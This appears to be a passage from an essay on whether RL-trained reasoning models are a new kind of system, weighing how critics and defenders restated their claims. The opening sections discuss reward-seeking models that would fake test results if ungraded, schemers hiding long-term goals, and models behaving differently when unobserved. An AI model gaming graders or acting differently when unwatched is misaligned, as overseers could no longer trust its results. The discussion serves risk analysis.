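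A low rate doesn't rule out reward-seeking, either. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. An old game-playing program that steered a boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A model is reward-seeking if it considers faking its test results but decides against it because a grader would notice, even though it does exactly what its developers want. Such a model would look the same as an honest one in Gray Swan's test.

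### Risk without new ability

Redwood Research groups reward-seekers with other "fitness-seekers", models that pursue whatever helps their behaviour survive training. Its *Fitness-Seekers* says such models are far from certain to arise. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers them more likely than schemers, which hide a long-term goal. It also considers them easier to defend against, because separate copies usually don't share a goal and many would settle for modest rewards. It still expects them to pose an enormous risk if they become far more capable than people.

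The change of training signal therefore matters for risk even if reinforcement learning adds no ability and only makes occasional behaviour reliable. This is welcome when the behaviour is solving equations, but it could also make a fault that was rare in the base model common, such as breaking promises when a grader rewards it. The amount of harm still depends on ability, since a model that can break into other companies' computers can do more damage in pursuit of a score than one that can only fake a test result.

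For the same reason, the imitation argument is no longer enough by itself to show that reasoning models will behave well. A developer would also have to show that a model still behaves well when it has reason to think that nobody is grading it, or that the grader rewards something else. The o3 experiment shows that at least one training run made a model worse in this respect, but the result did not replicate on Olmo 3, so it may not hold for every run.

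## How critics and defenders changed their accounts

In February 2025, Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez) argued that reasoning models are just language models. He wrote that people who had called language models a flawed route to useful reasoning were now explaining the progress by saying that o1 and R1 "are not just LLMs". He concluded that those who had called language models a dead end were wrong, and accused them of changing the terminology to hide this, which he called "unacceptable".

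He named nobody, but the charge fits several statements. Chollet decided that o3 was not an ordinary language model, and Kambhampati's group called o1 "fundamentally different" from its predecessors. But Ilge Akkaya of OpenAI used the same phrase about o1, so the phrase alone doesn't show that anyone was covering up a mistake.

The critics answer that they always asked for more than scale. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, quotes his own 2018 paper, which recommended keeping deep learning as "one tool among many" and combining it with symbolic methods. His opponents did sometimes claim that scale was enough. In May 2022, Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

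That answer is true, but doubts about scale were common before o1. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2023), said that nearly everyone, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, agreed that the language models of the day would not lead to superintelligence and that they lacked planning. Critics therefore deserve little credit for saying that something was missing, and what they said was missing matters more.

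Some people changed their minds. In early 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. According to Willison (2026), Knuth called the result a dramatic advance and wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". He did not argue that Claude was a new kind of system.

### A test for restated objections

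Suppose a critic predicts that a kind of system will fail at something, and a later system succeeds. The critic can fairly reply that they meant the older kind if they had said beforehand which feature would cause the failure and that feature has since changed.

| | The predicted failure still occurs | The predicted failure no longer occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **The named feature changed** | Changing it wasn't enough | The restatement is fair |
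| **The named feature stayed the same** | The objection stands | The objection was wrong |

If the critic never named a feature, success refutes the prediction. A critic could also pass the test by naming so many features that one was bound to change, so the change must also plausibly have produced the success. The same test applies to defenders, who should have named what later brought the gains and should not have promised successes that never came.

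| Critic | Before o1 | After o1 and o3 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | March 2022: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | February 2025: pure scaling has failed. July 2025: symbolic tools explain many of the recent gains | November: the Riemann proof is amazing, but it needed a human guide and Lean |
| LeCun | 2023: errors compound, and the cure is to stop being autoregressive | December 2025: language models with "new tweaks on RL" are never going to work | Reported in November: training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence |
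| Kambhampati | Early 2024: language models do approximate retrieval | Autumn 2024: o1 is an approximate reasoner | Reasoning models do approximate retrieval, which is closer to pattern matching than to reasoning |
| Chollet | June 2024: language models fetch stored programs and can't compose new ones | December 2024: o3 can, so it isn't an ordinary language model | February: models will master ARC's new games in about a year |

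### Marcus: were the missing symbols added?

Marcus had said that neural networks need symbols and explicit rules. In his July 2025 essay, he argued that companies had quietly added them. Since 2023, OpenAI's models had been able to call a Python interpreter, an ordinary symbolic program. He cited Chollet, who had written that a language model with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic, the usual term for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs.

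One of his examples is a five-by-five crossword grid that ChatGPT filled, apparently without running code. The fourth column read RCRCT, but ChatGPT listed it as REACT. Using code, o3 produced a grid in which every row and column is a word. But o3 was also trained differently, so the improvement can't be attributed to the tool alone. A graph xAI showed at the Grok 4 launch is better evidence because it compares scores on a hard exam with and without tools. Scores were much higher with tools. Koplow and colleagues later found that tools also helped greatly with long logical formulas.

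Marcus has a good case where a task needs a long, exact procedure, but a much weaker one for the jump in scores that started this debate. R1-Zero improved enormously on AIME without running any code while it answered. Marcus could point out that the program that checked its answers during training is symbolic, and he does mention DeepSeek's use of rules, but the model doesn't use that program when it answers a user. Marcus said in 2018 that reinforcement learning would not make neural networks less narrow, yet R1-Zero was still a neural network when its AIME scores rose.

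His definition of a hybrid has also become very broad. He suspects that GPT-4 wasn't a pure language model, because its guardrails may have included symbolic filters. By that standard, almost any commercial AI product is a hybrid, and he could count almost any success as support for his view.

Marcus made the same argument in April 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Leaked source code contained a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, which he compared to the work of the founders of symbolic AI in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. Testing this would require running an older model in the same program and a newer model in a simpler one.

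The ARC-AGI-3 games provide something close to this experiment. With the same standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 had two months earlier, so the model matters a great deal. A harness that preserved GPT-5.6's reasoning also helped it a lot, but this isn't quite the combination with symbolic AI that Marcus had in mind.

Marcus's forecasts have a mixed record. In July 2024, less than seven weeks before o1, he wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) that generative AI "will soon flame out", though it wouldn't completely disappear. That forecast was wrong. His forecast in February 2025 was better. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), he accepted that giving models more time to reason would help for a while, and expected it to work mainly in mathematics and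 coding, where companies can generate large amounts of verified data. Progress did come first in mathematics, but Epoch AI had already made a similar forecast, and Marcus didn't say how far the models would improve. He thought the companies were making "mild improvements".

That essay's main claim was that pure scaling had failed. The evidence from the period it covers supports this fairly well, because OpenAI gained much more from reasoning training than from the better base model behind GPT-4.5. But the company's base models began to improve quickly again in 2026. In December 2025, Marcus wrote in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that he had said scaling would never lead to general intelligence, and that it hadn't. By then, no leading company was relying on pretraining alone, so nobody was still testing the pure scaling he had in mind.

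### LeCun: is the problem autoregression or text?

LeCun's argument about compounding errors fares worst on this test because it was so specific. In posts reproduced in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), he allowed that training could lower the error rate but said that a real solution would require making language models "non auto-regressive". The failure he predicted did not occur in R1, which is still autoregressive but gives long answers that are more accurate than GPT-4o's short ones.

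Some evidence suggests that Yann LeCun once held a milder view. According to an attendee's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), he said that putting a planner or a chain of thought on top of a language model could solve the problem. If the notes are accurate, he named almost exactly what changed. But according to the same notes, he also predicted that ChatGPT would fade away. He can't take credit for the milder view while continuing to defend the stronger one, and he still called autoregressive models doomed in his slides the next year.

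LeCun's account of reasoning models changed less than one might expect. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation published in Daedalus, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss systems in which a language model writes many candidates and a separate network chooses the best. LeCun says that these are "no longer pure LLMs" and that a pure LLM does no search. His description reasonably fits OpenAI's method for scoring 93% on AIME, which was to rank 1,000 samples. It doesn't cover R1, which backtracks within a single text and has no second network to choose among candidates. LeCun would have to say either that R1 is a pure language model that can search, or that its backtracking isn't search.

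He also said there that developers must train a language model for every situation it may meet, and that it produces nonsense when a question falls outside its training. This still describes some failures fairly, but as a general rule it is hard to reconcile with the unit distance proof, or with Astra working out the rules of games without being told them.

LeCun's other objection concerns the physical world, and he has made it his main one since leaving Meta in November 2025. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports on AMI, the startup he founded, which builds "world models". A world model predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. To plan, a system tries out sequences of actions in the model until it finds one that reaches its goal. LeCun told an audience at Brown University in April that such models would have to learn from images, video,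 audio and scientific data (Brown University, 2026).

In a debate with Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown, which The Decoder covered in December 2025, LeCun explained why text prediction doesn't carry over to video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. He proposes discarding the details that can't be predicted, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree, and predicting an abstract description of what remains.

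He also compared a large language model's training data with what a child sees. The model trains on about 30 trillion words, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes. (The Decoder gives the rate as 20 megabytes per second, which over 16,000 waking hours comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, ten times the total in the same article. The comparison works with either figure.) Yet the child understands gravity and solid objects, while no robot can reliably clear a dinner table.

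The weakness of this comparison is that a byte of video usually carries much less information than a byte of text, because most of each frame repeats the previous one. People blind from birth also learn how objects behave, with far less data. Adam Brown replied that the models could solve olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, and that he saw no sign that progress was slowing.

In slides he showed at Harvard, LeCun (2024) had already objected that language models know little about the underlying reality, so he didn't invent this objection as a retreat after o1. By the test, it mostly stands, because the robots still can't do the housework, but it is narrower than it was. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment with the ARC-AGI-3 games, language models wrote programs to predict each game and used them to plan their moves. Such a program is a world model by LeCun's own definition,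 though only of a small grid with fixed rules.

On 30 November, ten days after the release of the Riemann proof, Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported a recent interview in which LeCun said that a system trained only on written data can never reach human-level intelligence. This claim seems hard to disprove, because the leading models already take images as well as text. If one of them reached that level, LeCun could say that it hadn't learned from text alone.

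LeCun had also predicted by March 2025 that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current kind, according to AIM Research's *Yann LeCun Calls LLMs ‘Token Generators’ While Llama Hits a Billion Downloads*. That forecast runs until about 2030. In a conversation excerpted by Kim (2025) in *Why LLMs will never get us to AGI*, he called the idea of reaching superintelligence with more synthetic data and new forms of reinforcement learning "complete bullshit". Nobody has reached superintelligence that way, so this forecast is also unresolved.

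### Kambhampati and Chollet: changes of mind that can be checked

Kambhampati had objected that he saw nothing in language models' training that would teach them to search. Training then changed, and o1 solved about half of the disguised planning problems, almost all of which earlier models had failed. Within weeks of o1's release, his group published a paper calling it an approximate reasoner. This was a fair restatement of his position, because his objection had been about how the earlier models were trained. It also corrected his earlier claim that training on planning problems would only turn planning into retrieval.

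Kambhampati's return to "approximate retrieval" in 2026 is harder to judge. By then, Gemini had solved most of a new set of planning tasks with every name disguised. If retrieval can do that, the term no longer implies that a model will fail on disguised problems, the test that had given it its meaning. His group's finding that o1 broke down on larger problems has held up better. Marcus credits Kambhampati as perhaps the first to show this, months before Apple's researchers did.

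Chollet has the best record among the critics, because he had named both the missing feature and the result that would change his mind. The feature was composing a new procedure while answering, which he had called "everything" three months before o1. When o3 did well on ARC, he publicly called it a breakthrough. But he was wrong about the mechanism. He assumed the new ability must come from a search program around the model, which let him keep thinking that language models themselves lacked it. That part of his account fits Sanfilippo's charge.

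He had also told Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years, partly because language models drew attention and money away from other ideas. Six months later, he praised an OpenAI language model. His claim about the setback can't be tested, but it looks much less plausible than it did. His 2026 forecast that models would master the new games in about a year was more accurate, as Astra needed about seven months.

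### Sutton: experience, not imitation

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, is an awkward critic for the defenders because they often cite his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". The essay argues that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and many people took language models as the best example.

In September 2025, Richard Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that reasoning models weren't a new paradigm. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what would happen if it acted. He didn't consider predicting the next token a real goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world and the model gets no feedback afterwards on whether it did the right thing. The model also doesn't keep learning once people use it. Patel suggested that learning from experience could start from imitation. Sutton thought that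 researchers who start from human knowledge tend to keep relying on it, and that systems that learn from experience alone will overtake theirs.

Patel also raised the olympiad medals. Sutton replied that mathematics was different because working out the consequences of assumptions is like ordinary planning, and a model can have the goal of finding a proof. Learning how the physical world behaves, he said, requires experience of it.

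RLVR gives a model part of what Sutton said was missing, since the model acts, gets a reward and changes, but only during training and on problems that someone else has chosen. His reply about mathematics, which he made before the famous proofs, is therefore a fair restatement of his position. His view that starting from human text is a trap has less support so far. The models that produced those proofs started from human text, and no system that learned without it has matched them, though Sutton gave no date by which one would.

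Marcus counts Sutton's keynote at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025 among the signs that the field was coming round to his own view. But Marcus favors neurosymbolic methods, whereas Sutton told Nature that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted part is "probably a mistake", according to Scientific American. The same article quotes LeCun calling neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Marcus later announced, in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, that LeCun had changed his mind. He based this mainly on a company's mission statement that reminded him of his own 2020 proposals. The critics agree that something is missing but disagree about what, so no single result could prove them all right.

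### The defenders move too

Taken literally, de Freitas's claim about scale does not fit the evidence, because larger models trained on more text did not bring the gains of late 2024 and 2025. But Marcus quotes only part of the claim. De Freitas also listed better memory, more kinds of data, and learning both online and offline among the things to work on. The full claim is more sensible but much harder to refute, for the same reason that a critic's long list of missing features is hard to refute.

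Some defenders have also changed what they mean by "scaling". In 2022, the word mostly meant using more parameters, text and computation in pretraining. By 2025, it also covered reinforcement learning and longer answers, so people could say that scaling had continued without interruption. The broader use isn't wrong, since both methods give better results with more computation. But people who predicted in 2022 that pretraining would be enough did not predict o1, which also relied on these methods.

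In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, told Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well enough requires understanding the reality that produced the text, and that this might take a model beyond human performance. He expected next-token prediction to go very far, but thought it probably wasn't the final form of general intelligence.

In November 2024, Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. At NeurIPS the next month, he said that pretraining "as we know it" would end because there is only one internet. He named agents, synthetic data and inference-time computation as possible successors. A year later, he told Patel that the field had returned to an "age of research". He thought models still generalised far worse than people, and compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours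 and isn't much good at anything else.

He was right about where the next gains would come from, but he may have been too gloomy about pretraining, given how quickly OpenAI's base models improved in 2026. With the qualification "as we know it", his claim still holds if that improvement came largely from synthetic text. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it did. But the qualification is vague enough to fit almost any outcome.

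Noam Brown has the best forecasting record of the people discussed here. Before joining OpenAI, he built poker programs and found that letting one think for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger. When he announced his move in July 2023, he said a general version of this method would be hugely valuable even if it made answers 1,000 times slower and more expensive. He asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had described the feature, its cost and one of the eventual results 14 months before o1. He didn't predict that the model would work by writing one long text, and he was as unsure as anyone how to build it.

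Brown doesn't think reasoning training replaced pretraining. In a June 2025 podcast, he said that reasoning training would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2, much as a pigeon doesn't get better at chess by thinking harder. Zelikman and colleagues had found the same thing when they tried to start STaR with GPT-2.

In August 2024, a month before o1 was released, Andrej Karpathy wrote that training chatbots on human ratings was "just barely" reinforcement learning, because the reward measures what people like rather than whether the model has solved the problem. He compared it to training a Go program on people's opinions of board positions. He said nobody had yet convincingly shown real reinforcement learning with a language model at scale on open-ended problems.

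He still has reservations. In the October 2025 interview in which he complained about sucking supervision through a straw, he called reinforcement learning terrible but said that everything before it was much worse. He also expected AI agents to take about a decade to work like a good employee. In his December review of the year, he described RLVR as a new main stage of training and credited it with most of 2025's progress. He added that models had improved sharply in areas close to problems with checkable answers, but could still make a schoolchild's mistakes elsewhere.
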